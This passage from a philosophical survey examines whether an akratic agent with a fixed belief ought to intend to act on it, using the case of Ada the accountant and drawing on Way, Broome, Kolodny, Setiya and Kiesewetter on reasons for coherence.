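Other oughts work differently. Suppose Ada ought to post a letter. On the standard logic of "ought", it follows that she ought to post it or burn it. If the last post has gone, nobody would infer that she ought to burn it. It was true that she ought to post it or burn it only because she ought to post it, and burning it was never a way of doing anything she had reason to do. The argument depends on whether the requirement that Ada be coherent is more like the one about the library book or the one about the letter.

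A numerical example shows how an ought can lapse when options disappear. The illustrative numbers measure how well each of Ada's four possible states fits all of her reasons, and a higher number means a better fit.

| Ada's state | Value | Is "B → I" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the belief nor the intention | 10 | Yes |
| The belief alone | 8 | No |
| The intention alone | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | Yes |

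The states without the intention score well because she ought to stay. She loses two points for the belief because it is false and distresses her.

Suppose that a person ought to make something true just when it is true in the best state open to her. If all four states are open, the best is worth 10. The conditional is true in that state, so Ada ought to make it true, as the first step claims. If her belief is fixed, only two states are open: the belief without the intention, worth 8, and the belief with the intention, worth 0. The best is now the akratic state, in which she has the belief without the intention. The conditional is false in that state, so Ada no longer ought to make it true. She ought to go on not intending to resign.

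On this account of "ought", the argument is valid. If the best open state makes the conditional true, and every open state includes the belief, then the best open state also includes the intention. But with these numbers, the first two steps can't both be true. The first is true when all four states are open, and the second requires that only the two states with the belief are open. Someone who establishes the first step by looking at all four states can't still rely on it after fixing the belief, because it is then false.

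The same test gives the expected answer in Chisholm's case. When it is too late for the man to go, the remaining states are staying at home quietly and staying at home having told the neighbours he is coming. Staying quiet is better, and the conditional "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in that state. The conditional ought still holds when he can no longer go, so we can detach the conclusion that he ought not to tell them. The conditional about Ada's belief, by contrast, no longer holds once she cannot change the belief. On this account, Greenspan's idea that we can detach once a condition is unalterable is therefore harmless, provided we check that the conditional ought still holds at that point.

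When all four states are open, Ada lacks the belief that she ought to resign in the best one. That makes "if Ada believes she ought to resign, she intends to" true in that state, but it also makes "if Ada believes she ought to resign, she does *not* intend to" true. On this account, she ought to make both conditionals true, and neither has any special connection with coherence. Defenders of the enkratic requirement want to make the stronger claim that there is something wrong with having the belief without the intention, whatever else is true of her.

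They could add this to the numbers by penalising the akratic state. The penalty would have to exceed 8, which is most of the distance between Ada's best state and her worst, to make the akratic state worse than having both the belief and the intention. Coherence would then matter more than the charity's need for an accountant and her father's income together. If it did matter that much, she ought to intend to resign when she can't drop the belief, and the conclusion of the argument would be true, which few people will find plausible.

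The argument therefore works only if the ought doesn't depend on which of the available states is best. Like the requirement about the library book, it must apply with full force even when one way of complying is gone. Philosophers who say that people always ought to be coherent, just because incoherence is irrational, accept an ought of this kind, and the argument is a serious problem for them. Way gives up the claim that people always ought to be means-end coherent. He keeps only a reason for coherence that is conclusive among object-given reasons but may be outweighed by state-given ones, and he denies that this reason passes to the intention. Michael Bratman holds that the reason to be coherent disappears when a person can no longer revise her ends.

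### Reasons for one thing or the other

A second argument needs no fixed belief. It starts from the weaker claim that Ada has *a reason* to be coherent:

1. Ada has a reason either to lack the belief that she ought to resign or to intend to resign.
2. If a person has a reason to do one thing or another, she has a reason to do each.
3. So Ada has a reason to intend to resign.

This argument, too, originally targeted the requirement on means and ends. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) reconstructs it from Raz's work. On Raz's view, a reason for a disjunction (this or that) is a reason for each disjunct, as with the two brands of milk. Rippon distinguishes this principle from Raz's principle about plans that facilitate an action. Intending to resign is enough to make the disjunction "lack the belief or have the intention" true, whereas catching a bus is only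 a step towards being in Oxford. Raz derives both principles from the more general idea that people have reason to do whatever will bring them into conformity with their reasons.

Rippon wants to resist the argument because he thinks reasons to be coherent explain an important difference. People who take the means to ends they have no reason to pursue still seem rational in a way, which he calls being clever, while people who have such ends but fail to take the means seem irrational, or obtuse. If there were reasons to take the means only to worthwhile ends, it would be hard to say what the clever do better than the obtuse. A reason not to have an end while failing to take the means to it explains the difference, without implying that someone can acquire a reason to drink petrol merely by resolving to fill her stomach with some liquid or other.

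If Raz is right, however, reasons for intentions are much more common than even this example suggests. Way points out that a person would have them even without having the relevant end. You can't move your green books from the shelf to the roof without first taking them down, so you would have a reason to intend to take them down, even if you had never thought of keeping books on a roof. The corresponding result for akrasia is just as odd. Ada's colleague Ben has never believed that *he* ought to resign. If he has a reason to either lack that belief or intend to resign, then by Raz's principle he has a reason to intend to resign. He also has a reason to intend to become a beekeeper, since he has a reason to either lack the belief that he ought to become one or intend to become one.

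Raz might exclude Ben by appealing to the idea behind the principle. Ben already conforms to the requirement, so an intention to resign wouldn't bring him into conformity with it. This would confine the new reasons to akratic people like Ada. But then the principle would no longer be that a reason for a disjunction is always a reason for each disjunct.

A more general difficulty is that any state of affairs can be described as a disjunction. Ada has a reason to telephone the auditors. Telephoning them means either telephoning and insulting them or telephoning and not insulting them. If a reason for a disjunction is a reason for each disjunct, she has a reason to telephone and insult them. According to Rippon, Raz's argument looks plausible only because we tend to misunderstand claims of the form "she has a reason to do this or that". We might take such a claim to mean that she has a reason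 for each option, just as we infer from a host's "you may have tea or coffee" that we may have tea and that we may have coffee.

Supporters of Raz's principle can accept these strange reasons and say they sound absurd only because they are so weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply undermines their own objection to the wide reading. If we can accept a very weak reason to do something terrible because it would relieve hunger, we can also accept a very weak reason for the politician to intend to kill his rival. Likewise, a defender of the wide reading could grant that Ada has some reason to intend to resign, but add that her reasons to stay easily outweigh it.

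This concession is a much bigger problem if Ada cannot change her belief. According to the principle about necessary means, a reason for an end is an equally strong reason for the means necessary to it. So if Ada has conclusive reason to be coherent, and can be coherent only by intending to resign, she can't dismiss her reason to intend to resign as weak.

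## Replies that stop the ought from passing to the intention

A defender of the wide reading can accept that Ada has conclusive reason to be coherent and still deny that this reason passes to the intention to resign. The transmission principles are most convincing for actions. If Ada ought to file the accounts and needs a signature to do so, she ought to get the signature. But being coherent consists in having some attitudes and lacking others, and reasons may not pass from one attitude to another in the same way.

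### Kavka's toxin

The offer of money for intending to drink a toxin comes from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). In his version, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon you will already have won or lost the money.

The illness is an object-given reason against the intention, and the prize is a state-given reason for it. Reasons for belief divide in the same way. Evidence that God exists is an object-given reason to believe that he does. Pascal's wager, which appeals to the infinite benefit of believing, offers at most a state-given reason.

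Many philosophers deny that state-given reasons are reasons for the attitude. They say the prize gives you a reason to *want* to intend to drink, and to try to get yourself to intend it, but no reason to intend it. Way doesn't take sides, but he thinks only object-given reasons matter to whether someone is rational. Someone who knows about the prize and can't form the intention is unlucky rather than irrational, whereas someone who believes something despite compelling evidence against it is irrational. So if a reason for coherence is meant to explain why incoherence is irrational, it should be object-given.

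The most familiar candidates for a reason to be coherent are that coherent people achieve more of what they ought to achieve, and that nobody could have intentions at all without being disposed to intend the means to their ends. Kolodny rejected both because at best they are reasons to have a coherent disposition, not to be coherent on every occasion. Way adds that both are state-given, because they concern the advantages or the nature of a pattern of attitudes and not what the attitudes are about.

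His own candidate is simpler. Jane intends to count the blades of grass in her garden but doesn't intend to keep a record. On his view, the reason against this combination is just that she can't finish the count without a record. This fact is about counting and recording, not her intentions, and it doesn't depend on any benefit of having coherent intentions. She can respond to it directly by deciding to keep a record or giving up the count.

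### Harry's donation

Way argues that a state-given reason for one attitude is also a reason for another attitude that would bring it about. Suppose Sam would be happier if she believed that she deserved an A in biology, and that she would believe this if she believed that her teacher had made a mistake. Believing that the teacher made a mistake would then benefit her too, because it would lead to the belief that makes her happier.

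By contrast, object-given reasons for one attitude don't pass to another attitude that helps bring it about. Suppose Sam will accept that humans descended from apes only if she also accepts that this was part of God's plan. Her evidence about human descent may be excellent, but it doesn't become evidence about God's plan just because she needs the second belief to accept the first. Similarly, a desire to wash one's hands over and over might cause a desire for psychological help, but even if the help is worth wanting, that doesn't make the washing worth wanting.

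Harry's case extends the point to intentions. Harry can afford to give money to charity, and the money would do a lot of good, so he has an object-given reason to intend to give it. But he is psychologically unable to intend to give unless he also intends to boast about it to his colleagues. He will have the chance to give before he has the chance to boast, so he can give without boasting. Boasting would only irritate everyone, so he has no reason to do it, and therefore no object-given reason to intend to.

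As described, Harry's case is a counterexample only to the principle about necessary means, but the argument about Ada relies only on the narrower principle about means that are both necessary and sufficient. Way says we can easily modify his examples to apply to the narrower principle too. Suppose that whenever Harry looks forward to boasting, he can't help intending to give. Intending to boast is then both necessary and sufficient for intending to give, and he still has no reason to boast.

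None of this affects Ada's reason to get a signature. If Harry's employer doubled every donation that staff announced to their colleagues, telling his colleagues would help the charity, so Harry would have a reason to tell them and a reason to intend to do so. Way accepts that reasons pass from actions to the means to those actions. He denies only that object-given reasons pass from one attitude to another because having the second is a means to having the first.

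The smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke is in a position similar to Harry's. Because he can't smoke without buying cigarettes, he has an object-given reason not to intend to smoke without intending to buy them. He can comply with this reason only by intending to buy them. But he has conclusive object-given reason to intend to buy them only if he has conclusive reason to buy them, and his inability to change his mind about smoking doesn't give him one.

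Harry's case differs from the smoker's in that Harry's intention to boast brings about a separate intention, whereas the smoker's intention to buy cigarettes is itself what makes him coherent. A case about belief suggests that this difference doesn't matter. Suppose Ada can't give up the false belief that the charity's bank shuts at four. Since the bank can't both shut at four and be open at five, she has an object-given reason not to believe both. She can comply with that reason only by not believing that the bank is open at five. But her inability to give up the first belief is not evidence that the bank is shut at five, and if the opening hours are on the door, she has excellent evidence that it is open.

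One could also try to revive the argument by mixing the two kinds of reason. Harry may have a *state-given* reason to intend to boast, since that intention would lead to a donation. Perhaps the smoker's object-given reason to be coherent likewise produces a state-given reason to intend to buy cigarettes. Way replies that Harry has his state-given reason only because the intention helps bring about an action that does good. Intending to buy cigarettes doesn't help bring about anything the smoker has reason to do, nor does intending to resign in Ada's case.

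One objection to this reply is that the smoker may be unable to satisfy both the ought to be coherent and the ought not to intend to buy cigarettes. Kiesewetter used the case of the doctor's appointment to argue that two oughts can never conflict like this. Way could answer that oughts for attitudes are less closely tied to ability than oughts for actions. People are often unable to believe what their evidence supports, but this doesn't weaken the evidence. This answer is plausible for belief, where most of the examples come from, but harder to assess for intention, because people usually control what they intend.

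### The demon

If people always ought to be coherent, they ought to be coherent even when it would be disastrous. In a case that Way takes from Reisner, an evil demon will kill you unless you intend some end without intending the means necessary to it. It seems you ought to be incoherent in this case, since staying alive is far more important than having coherent intentions.

A defender might claim instead that there is always *some* reason to be coherent. Way thinks this is too weak to explain why something has definitely gone wrong when a person intends an end but not the means, since people constantly and blamelessly fail to do things they have some reason to do. He proposes that the reason for coherence is conclusive among the object-given reasons. The demon's threat is a state-given reason, so it can settle what you ought to do without affecting how the object-given reasons compare.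 Way thinks the threat does make it the case that you ought to be incoherent, though his account doesn't require this. The toxin puzzle has the same structure, with the illness decisive among the object-given reasons and the prize decisive among the state-given ones.

This answer gives another reason to doubt that Ada ought to be coherent once her belief is fixed. People who intend to resign usually do, so the charity would probably lose its accountant if Ada became coherent. That loss is a state-given reason against coherence, and it may outweigh the object-given reason in favour.

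### A reason for Ada

Way's object-given reason is a fact about means and ends. To use his reply for akrasia, we have to find a different fact that gives Ada a reason not to believe that she ought to resign while lacking the intention to.

The reason can't be that she ought to resign, though that is the obvious suggestion, because it is false that she ought to, and a falsehood can't be a reason for anything. If she had stolen the money, it would be true, but it would then show that she had conclusive reason to intend to resign whatever she believed, and no further reason against a combination of attitudes would be needed.

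False beliefs about means raise a similar problem. If the smoker is wrong that he needs to buy cigarettes, because a friend has left a packet in his kitchen, no fact about means and ends can be his reason. Way handles such cases by making rationality depend on what would be a reason if the person's beliefs were true. For defenders of the wide reading, this method gives the wrong result for Ada. The smoker's belief, if true, would be a reason not to have one intention without the other, but Ada's belief that she ought to resign, if true, would mean that she had conclusive reason simply to intend to resign. On this method, rationality therefore requires the intention whenever she has the belief, which is the narrow reading.

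Perhaps some fact holds whether or not Ada's belief is true. The means-end fact counts against Jane's combination of intentions because it makes finishing the count without a record impossible. Way relies on impossibility again when he considers where object-given reasons for intentions come from. They normally come from reasons for action, so one might expect his reason for coherence to come from a reason for Jane to keep a record if she is going to finish counting. But many philosophers think there can be no reason to do something that one can't fail to do, and Jane can't fail to do this. Way replies with the example of a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. You can't see the show, so on their view there is no reason not to see it. There is still a reason not to *intend* to see it, namely that you can't. He argues that this reason is object-given, since intending to see the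 show would be a mistake of some kind even if a billionaire offered you a large prize for intending it.

No outcome in Ada's case is impossible in this way. It could be true both that she ought to resign and that she stays, since thieves often stay in their jobs.

A more promising fact is that, if Ada ought to resign, she ought to intend to resign. This is true whether or not she stole the money, provided that reasons for doing something are also reasons for intending to do it. So her belief that she ought to resign can't be true while her lack of an intention to resign is as it should be. This resembles the fact that two claims can't both be true, which seems to be an object-given reason not to believe both. It doesn't depend on the benefits of coherence, and Ada could respond to it by reconsidering her belief or by deciding to resign.

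It doesn't perfectly match Way's reason, because it is partly about intending and not only about resigning. One might also say that it shows Ada only that she has made a mistake somewhere, and that what counts against her state is how little the budget error matters. But the error would matter just as little if she weren't akratic.

If we nevertheless accept this fact as an object-given reason, Way's reply works for Ada. Intending to resign is the only way she can comply, but that is a link between attitudes, like the one between Harry's two intentions. She has conclusive object-given reason to intend to resign only if she has conclusive reason to resign, and she doesn't.

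If we reject it and can find no alternative, the critic must say that Ada ought to be coherent for state-given reasons. Perhaps the conflict keeps her awake, and she would sleep if she made up her mind. State-given reasons do pass from one attitude to another, so she would have a reason to intend to resign. But better sleep isn't worth her job, so neither reason would be conclusive. If a donor promised to build a hospital on the condition that Ada is coherent at midnight, it might be true that she ought to intend to resign, but that would no longer be absurd to say.

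So the reply works for akrasia as well as for means and ends, but a defender who adopts it may have to give up the claim that Ada always goes against a conclusive reason when she is incoherent.

### Coherence as a demand on beliefs

Setiya's own solution was cognitivism, which turns the demand to intend the means into a demand on beliefs. It relies on the point that reasons for belief don't pass from ends to means. Way later generalised this point.

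Cognitivism depends on what Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, calls the Strong Belief Thesis, that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Applied to the smoker, the derivation he describes goes like this:

1. The smoker intends to smoke, so he believes that he will smoke.
2. He believes that he will smoke only if he intends to buy cigarettes.
3. Rationality requires that, if a person believes one thing and believes that it implies another, she believes the other as well.
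4. So rationality requires the smoker to believe that he intends to buy cigarettes, or else to give up one of the beliefs in steps 1 and 2.

The third step has wide scope. If the smoker can't give up his intention to smoke, he can't give up the belief that comes with it either, and he may be able to comply only by believing that he intends to buy cigarettes. But a reason to believe this would have to be evidence that it is true. His inability to drop another belief is not evidence of that, just as Ada's fixed belief about the bank was not evidence of its opening hours.

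The fourth step does not by itself establish the requirement that Setiya wants, because a person can believe that he intends something without intending it. For example, someone may sincerely believe that he intends to ring his sister on Sunday when he only wishes he were the kind of brother who did. Setiya tries to close this gap by arguing that, in these circumstances, a false belief about one's own intentions would also be a failure of theoretical reason. Bratman and Brunero both argue that the gap remains.

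### Logs, bicycles and Farmer Joe

Other objections are to the Strong Belief Thesis itself. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on autopilot when he rides. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Brunero adds the case of a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he can.

Gilbert Harman responds that the man intends only to *try* to lift the log. Brunero argues that this saves the thesis but makes it useless. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He seems to be means-end incoherent. But he can try to lift the log with straight legs, as he did last time. If he intends only to try, he isn't failing to intend a means he believes necessary, and the cognitivist can't explain what is wrong with him.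 David Velleman suggests that "intend" is ambiguous between planning on an outcome and having it as a goal, and that only planning involves the belief. Brunero similarly replies that people with goals are also incoherent if they don't intend the necessary means, so the cognitivist's explanation would leave out some cases it was supposed to cover.

Velleman also asks why intentions would have to be consistent if a person could have them without believing that she will succeed. Brunero replies with the example of Farmer Joe, who grows five kinds of fruit and takes a random four to market each day. If you know this, you can reasonably think it more likely than not that you will buy apples, and likewise for oranges, plums, pears and peaches. On some views, such as Robert Audi's, intending requires no more confidence than that. Yet you would be irrational to intend to buy all five, since you know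 that Joe will bring only four. So intentions can be at fault for inconsistency even when the person doesn't believe that she will carry out each one.

Setiya's most powerful argument for the thesis that intention entails belief, by his own assessment, is that people express both intentions and beliefs by saying "I am going to do it", which would make sense if an intention always brought a belief with it. Yair Levy, in *Why Cognitivism?*, offers two other explanations. The sentence may express an intention directly, much as "I'd like an espresso" expresses a desire, without asserting that anything will happen. Or the speaker may assert that she will do it, and listeners may infer from ordinary conversational conventions that she expects to succeed. Levy concludes that nobody has given a good reason to accept that intention entails belief, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't. The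 thesis still has defenders, including Clark, who argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending entails having a belief, even though the intention isn't even partly that belief.

Cognitivists can also try a weaker thesis. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) assumes only that a person who intends something believes it to be *possible*. According to Wallace, an incoherent traveller believes that she can go to New York, that she can go only if she intends to buy a ticket, and that she doesn't intend to buy one, and these beliefs clash. Brunero thinks they may not clash, because she may believe only that she can't go *without* intending to buy a ticket. He compares Hank, who can go to Nashville, can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, and isn't going to Tennessee. These can all be true at once, because Hank could go to both.

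Brunero then repairs Wallace's account and allows that cognitivists may be able to show that every means-end incoherent person has incoherent beliefs. He still doubts that the beliefs *explain* the irrationality, partly because a good explanation should extend to closely related practical requirements, and cognitivism doesn't seem to. He also thinks that, once we take account of everything that rationality demands of beliefs, cognitivism makes false predictions about how people may rationally escape from incoherence. For example, the price of a ticket can be a good reason to stop intending to go to New York, even if it is poor evidence about whether one will go.

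### What Ada expects to do

Even if all these objections fail and intending always involves believing, cognitivism still has trouble with akrasia. Brunero says in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* that, on Wallace's version, the beliefs that conflict when someone is means-end incoherent are about ordinary matters of fact. But Ada's belief is about what she ought to do, and she can consistently hold it while expecting to stay.

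A cognitivist could connect Ada's belief that she ought to resign with the belief that she will by adding a third belief, that she always does what she ought to do. She would then be required either to believe that she will resign or to revise one of her other beliefs. But then only people with a high opinion of themselves could be irrational in this way. An accountant who knew that she had never followed her conscience could consistently believe that she ought to resign and expect to stay, yet she would be just as akratic.

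It also would not help to say that rationality simply requires people to believe that they will do what they believe they ought to do. The accountant would then have to expect herself to resign, despite all the evidence of her past behaviour. Even if she did expect it, she might only be predicting that she will break under the pressure by March, which is not the same as intending to resign.

*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* proposes the more ambitious step of reducing the whole faculty of practical reason to theoretical reason, while granting that weighing up what to do seems very different from working out what to believe. Explaining akrasia this way would require an account of both the judgement that one ought to act and the intention. The account would have to imply that something is wrong with judging that one ought to resign while expecting to stay.

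Setiya may not want an enkratic requirement at all. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (the subject of Silverstein's 2010 critical study, *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*), he accepts that people can knowingly act against their own judgement and denies that they must see what they do as justified. He can therefore treat the smoker as irrational and say that Ada, who correctly expects to be at her desk next spring, needs to correct only her view of the budget.

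## Replies that deny a standing ought to be coherent

Giving up the enkratic requirement altogether is a drastic way to escape the argument from fixed belief. A less drastic way is to agree that akrasia is irrational but reject the first step, that Ada *ought* either to lack her belief or to intend to resign. That step assumes that people ought to be coherent whatever else is true of them. Several philosophers deny this, but they must then explain what is wrong with akrasia if it isn't a failure to do what one ought.

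### Meat on Fridays

Broome (2007) points out in *Requirements* that someone can say Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays without having anything against eating meat on Fridays. Requirements come from many sources, such as law, convention, prudence and morality. Broome calls a requirement normative only if it gives you a reason to do what it requires. He thinks the requirements of morality and prudence obviously pass this test, perhaps with some qualifications. The requirements of convention seem not to pass it by themselves, though morality sometimes supports them because breaking a convention can upset people. He thinks it is a "genuine question" whether the requirements of rationality pass. He therefore avoids saying that someone "rationally ought" to do something, because "ought" suggests that we already know the answer.

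Someone who follows Broome can accept that rationality requires Ada not to be akratic without accepting the first step of the argument. But a critic might restate the whole argument in terms of what rationality requires:

1. Rationality requires of Ada that, if she believes she ought to resign, she intends to resign.
2. She cannot lose the belief.
3. So intending to resign is the only way she can make the conditional true, and it is enough to make it true.
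4. If rationality requires something of a person, and some means to it is both necessary and sufficient, rationality requires that means of her.
5. So rationality requires Ada to intend to resign.

The new fourth step needs its own defence, because the cases that support the principle about oughts don't support this step. Suppose the law requires Ada to pay a tax bill by Friday. She can pay it only by selling her piano, and the buyer will send the money straight to the tax office. If she ought to pay the bill, then plausibly she ought to sell the piano. But the law doesn't require her to sell the piano, even though it requires her to pay the bill.

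Broome models what he calls the source sense of "requires" on the law. In this sense, a source such as law or rationality has a set of requirements for each situation a person might be in, and it requires something of her just when that thing is in the set. The set need not include everything she must do to satisfy it. Nobody can be moral without being alive, for example, but it would be odd to say that morality requires people to be alive. Broome doubts that "requires" has any substantial logic. If prudence requires you to go to the office today, and also requires you to wear your suit if you go, he won't even assume that it requires you to wear your suit. If he is right, the critic can't derive the fourth step from the meaning of "requires", and has to show that it is true of rationality in particular.

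The argument works better if "requires" has what Broome calls the property sense. In this sense, "survival requires you to eat" means that you can't survive without eating, and "rationality requires you to do it" means that you can't be fully rational without doing it. Broome considers the sentence "If you jump from a plane, survival requires you to have a parachute." He gives it wide scope, since you can survive without a parachute by not jumping. But once you have jumped, you can no longer stay on board, so it is natural to say that survival now requires you to have a parachute. Ada's fixed belief puts her in a similar position. If we count only the states still open to her, she can't be fully rational without intending to resign, so in this sense rationality requires her to intend it.

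The result is even stranger if Ada's fixed belief breaks some other requirement of rationality. Then she can't be fully rational whatever she does, so everything is trivially a necessary condition of her being fully rational. Rationality would require her to intend to resign, to intend to stay, and to do everything else as well. Broome recognises this problem and says we have to set the standard for being rational low enough for people to meet.

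Even where the argument returns, its conclusion isn't very objectionable. In the property sense, it means only that Ada will be less than fully rational as long as she believes she ought to resign and doesn't intend to. Anyone who thinks akrasia is irrational already accepts this. The conclusion would be objectionable if we added that Ada ought to do whatever rationality requires, but Broome leaves that open.

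Broome's reply makes it unclear why anyone should care about being irrational. We normally call people irrational to criticise them, but if nobody has any reason to be rational, the criticism seems no more serious than calling someone unfashionable. Broome considers the suggestion that everyone has "structural reasons" to be coherent, which would explain why irrationality matters. He objects that other reasons can outweigh a structural reason, whereas anyone who breaks a requirement of rationality is less than fully rational, however good her reasons for breaking it. This is an objection to defining rationality in terms of structural reasons, but such reasons could still exist. If they do, Ada's structural reason to be coherent might give her a reason to intend to resign once her belief is fixed. But her reasons to stay could outweigh it, so we couldn't conclude that she ought to intend to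 resign.

### Kolodny's question

If Ada ought to be coherent, she has conclusive reason to be, and some fact must be that reason. Kolodny asks what that fact is, usually as part of a general case against the idea that people have reason to do what rationality requires. Way lists the candidates Kolodny rejects as reasons for means-end coherence, and they are just as relevant to akrasia.

One candidate is that coherence pays off, but people don't achieve something they ought to achieve every time they are coherent. Ada would be coherent if she decided tonight to resign, but she would only lose a job she ought to keep. A tendency to be coherent more plausibly pays off over the years, but, as we saw, that is at best a reason to have the tendency. Similarly, you may have good reason to be the sort of person who bolts the door every night, but no reason to bolt it on the night your daughter is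 coming home late with only a latchkey.

Another candidate appeals to the nature of intention. Perhaps nobody counts as having intentions unless she is coherent. If this means that incoherence is impossible, it rules out Ada's state and that of Austin's diner with his two segments of ice cream. If it means only that anyone with intentions must be disposed to be coherent, Ada may well have this disposition. She may have intended to do what she believed she ought to do on every other occasion this year, but that doesn't tell us what reason she has to do so now.

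Way points out that the nature of intention could instead explain why some other fact is a reason to be coherent. It might be part of what it is to have intentions that this fact is such a reason. But we would still have to find the fact first.

Finally, coherence might be worth having for its own sake. Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to rank such "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Way adds that even if coherence has some value in itself, it is hard to believe that it has enough. In the earlier numerical example, coherence would have had to matter more than everything in favour of Ada's staying.

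Rejecting these candidates doesn't prove that there is no reason to be coherent. Way proposes his own candidate for means-end coherence, though a similar one for akrasia is harder to find. But anyone who claims that Ada always ought to be coherent has to identify a conclusive reason. Until they do, the argument from a fixed belief at most gives them another reason to withdraw the claim.

Kolodny denies that there are any requirements of rationality to be coherent as such. Broome explains this denial with the example of baldness, which requires you not to have much hair, in the sense that you can't be bald otherwise, but doesn't *prescribe* hair loss to anyone. Kolodny can agree that nobody is fully coherent while believing a contradiction, but he denies that this prescribes anything. His view is a version of myth theory, on which people who respond correctly to their reasons will be coherent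 anyway.

Broome gives a counterexample in which your reasons permit you to go to Paris and also permit you not to go. You might then intend to go and also intend not to go. Each intention is permissible, and having both might even be useful, because you would prepare for either outcome. You have responded correctly to your reasons, but your intentions contradict each other. Kolodny responds by giving up the idea that contradictory intentions always make a person less than fully rational, a move Broome calls "a desperate expedient".

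The Paris case is awkward for myth theory in general, but it doesn't show that an akratic person can respond correctly to all her reasons, because a myth theorist can say that it is a mistake to believe one *ought* to do what is merely permissible.

Broome's other reply applies to akrasia too. People often have to reason in order to respond to their reasons, and the rules of reasoning don't depend on whether the starting points are true or good. Ada could reason just as correctly from a false belief about the budget as from a true one about a theft. If she needs these rules in order to respond to her reasons, we can't treat them as mere by-products of responding to those reasons. Kolodny could accept rules for reasoning and still deny that anyone is required to be coherent, but he would then have to explain, without mentioning coherence, what makes some rules correct and others incorrect.

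### What her beliefs would support

Williams's man with the petrol has no reason to drink what is in his glass. But if it were gin, as he believes, he would have enough reason to take a sip, and Way thinks this partly explains why his intention is rational. Following Derek Parfit, Way says that a person has an *apparent reason* when she believes something that would be a reason if it were true. An attitude is rational if her apparent reasons for it are good enough, and rationally required if they are conclusive. Schroeder similarly distinguishes what a person objectively ought to do, which depends on the facts, from what she subjectively ought to do, which depends on her beliefs. Philosophers often call the considerations that determine the latter her subjective reasons.

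This view explains why rationality is connected to reasons even though people can rationally do what they ought not to do. It also explains when rationality and reasons agree. Way finds it plausible that if a person has no false beliefs and knows everything relevant apart from what she ought to do, rationality requires something of her only if she ought to do it.

This view seems to take us back to the narrow reading, on which rationality requires Ada to intend to resign as long as she believes she ought to, whether or not she could give up the belief. But the narrow reading no longer leads to bootstrapping. Ada's belief doesn't make it true that she ought to resign, any more than the man's belief turns petrol into gin. Her belief only makes rationality require her to intend something she ought not to intend.

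But unlike the man, who is wrong about what is in his glass, Ada isn't wrong about any ordinary fact, and the facts she knows support staying. If her beliefs about those facts are the only ones that matter, rationality requires her *not* to intend to resign, and her only mistake is believing that she should resign.

To get the opposite result, we have to include Ada's belief that she ought to resign. But then it isn't clear that we can ask what would be the case if all her beliefs were true. Many philosophers think that what people ought to do can't vary unless some other fact varies too. If so, then given the facts as Ada knows them, she couldn't be right that she ought to resign. We could say that her overall verdict takes priority because it is her view of how all her other reasons balance out. That seems reasonable, but it amounts to assuming that people are irrational if they don't intend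 what they conclude they ought to do, so the view would not explain why akrasia is irrational.

Broome objects to the related view that rationality consists in responding correctly to one's beliefs about reasons. He says some requirements impose "strict liability", so someone with contradictory beliefs is less than fully rational even if she believes there is nothing wrong with contradicting herself. Way's version can probably handle this case, since an apparent reason doesn't have to be a belief *about* reasons. If you believe the bank is open, then what you believe, if true, is a conclusive reason not to believe that it isn't open.

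Setiya noticed a further problem with this view when it is applied to means and ends. Suppose that the smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke has only true beliefs and knows all the relevant facts. Rationality requires him to be coherent, and people this well informed ought to do what rationality requires. So he ought to be coherent, and the argument that he ought to intend to buy cigarettes applies again. Replacing "ought" with "rationality requires" doesn't block that argument unless we also give up the idea that people this well informed ought to do what rationality requires.

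Ada's case is different. If she has only true beliefs, then her belief that she ought to resign is true, so she stole the money and ought to intend to resign. If her belief is false, she isn't in the ideal position where she ought to do what rationality requires. Someone who holds this view can therefore use it to resist the argument about akrasia, but not the argument about the smoker.

### Evidence for resigning

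Kiesewetter disagrees with Broome about whether people have reason to be rational. According to a review in the Zeitschrift für philosophische Literatur, his book argues that there is decisive reason to do what rationality requires. This does not commit him to the first step of the argument, because he denies that there is any special requirement to be coherent. As a reviewer of *The Normativity of Rationality* explains, he thinks that people with incoherent attitudes are always irrational because their reasons never sufficiently support all of those attitudes. The reviewer notes that Kolodny had already used the same strategy for some kinds of incoherence, and credits Kiesewetter with an especially clear and detailed version.

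Broome reports the view that a fact about the world is a reason for you only if it is part of your evidence. So Kiesewetter's diagnosis of akrasia depends on what evidence the akratic person has.

Suppose first that Ada's belief is well grounded. The bank has sent her another charity's statements by mistake, and they appear to show that her error cost her own charity its largest grant. She can't discover the mix-up. Her evidence supports the belief that she ought to resign. It also supports resigning, so on Kiesewetter's view she has decisive reason to intend to resign, and her fault is that she doesn't intend to.

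In the original story, she has read the trustees' message and knows how little the error mattered, so she has no grounds for believing that she ought to resign. She is at fault for holding that belief, but there is nothing wrong with her not intending to resign, because her evidence supports staying.

Whether Ada can change her belief makes no difference in either case. If it is well grounded and fixed, she ought to intend to resign because of the bank statements, not because she is stuck with the belief. If it is groundless and fixed, she still ought not to intend to resign, because her belief remains unsupported even though she can't give it up, just as a deluded person's does. Kiesewetter therefore avoids the false conclusion without changing what he says about akrasia when the belief is fixed.

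The standard logic of "ought" might offer another way to restore the first step. If Ada ought not to have her groundless belief, that logic implies that she ought *either* to lack the belief *or* to intend to resign. Kiesewetter also accepts that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do, so if the belief is fixed, he seems committed to saying that she ought to intend to resign. He can avoid this because, as his answer to White's tinfoil hat example showed, he isn't committed to the standard logic. But then his reply to the argument about Ada works only if it is false that people ought to do whatever is implied by what they ought to do.

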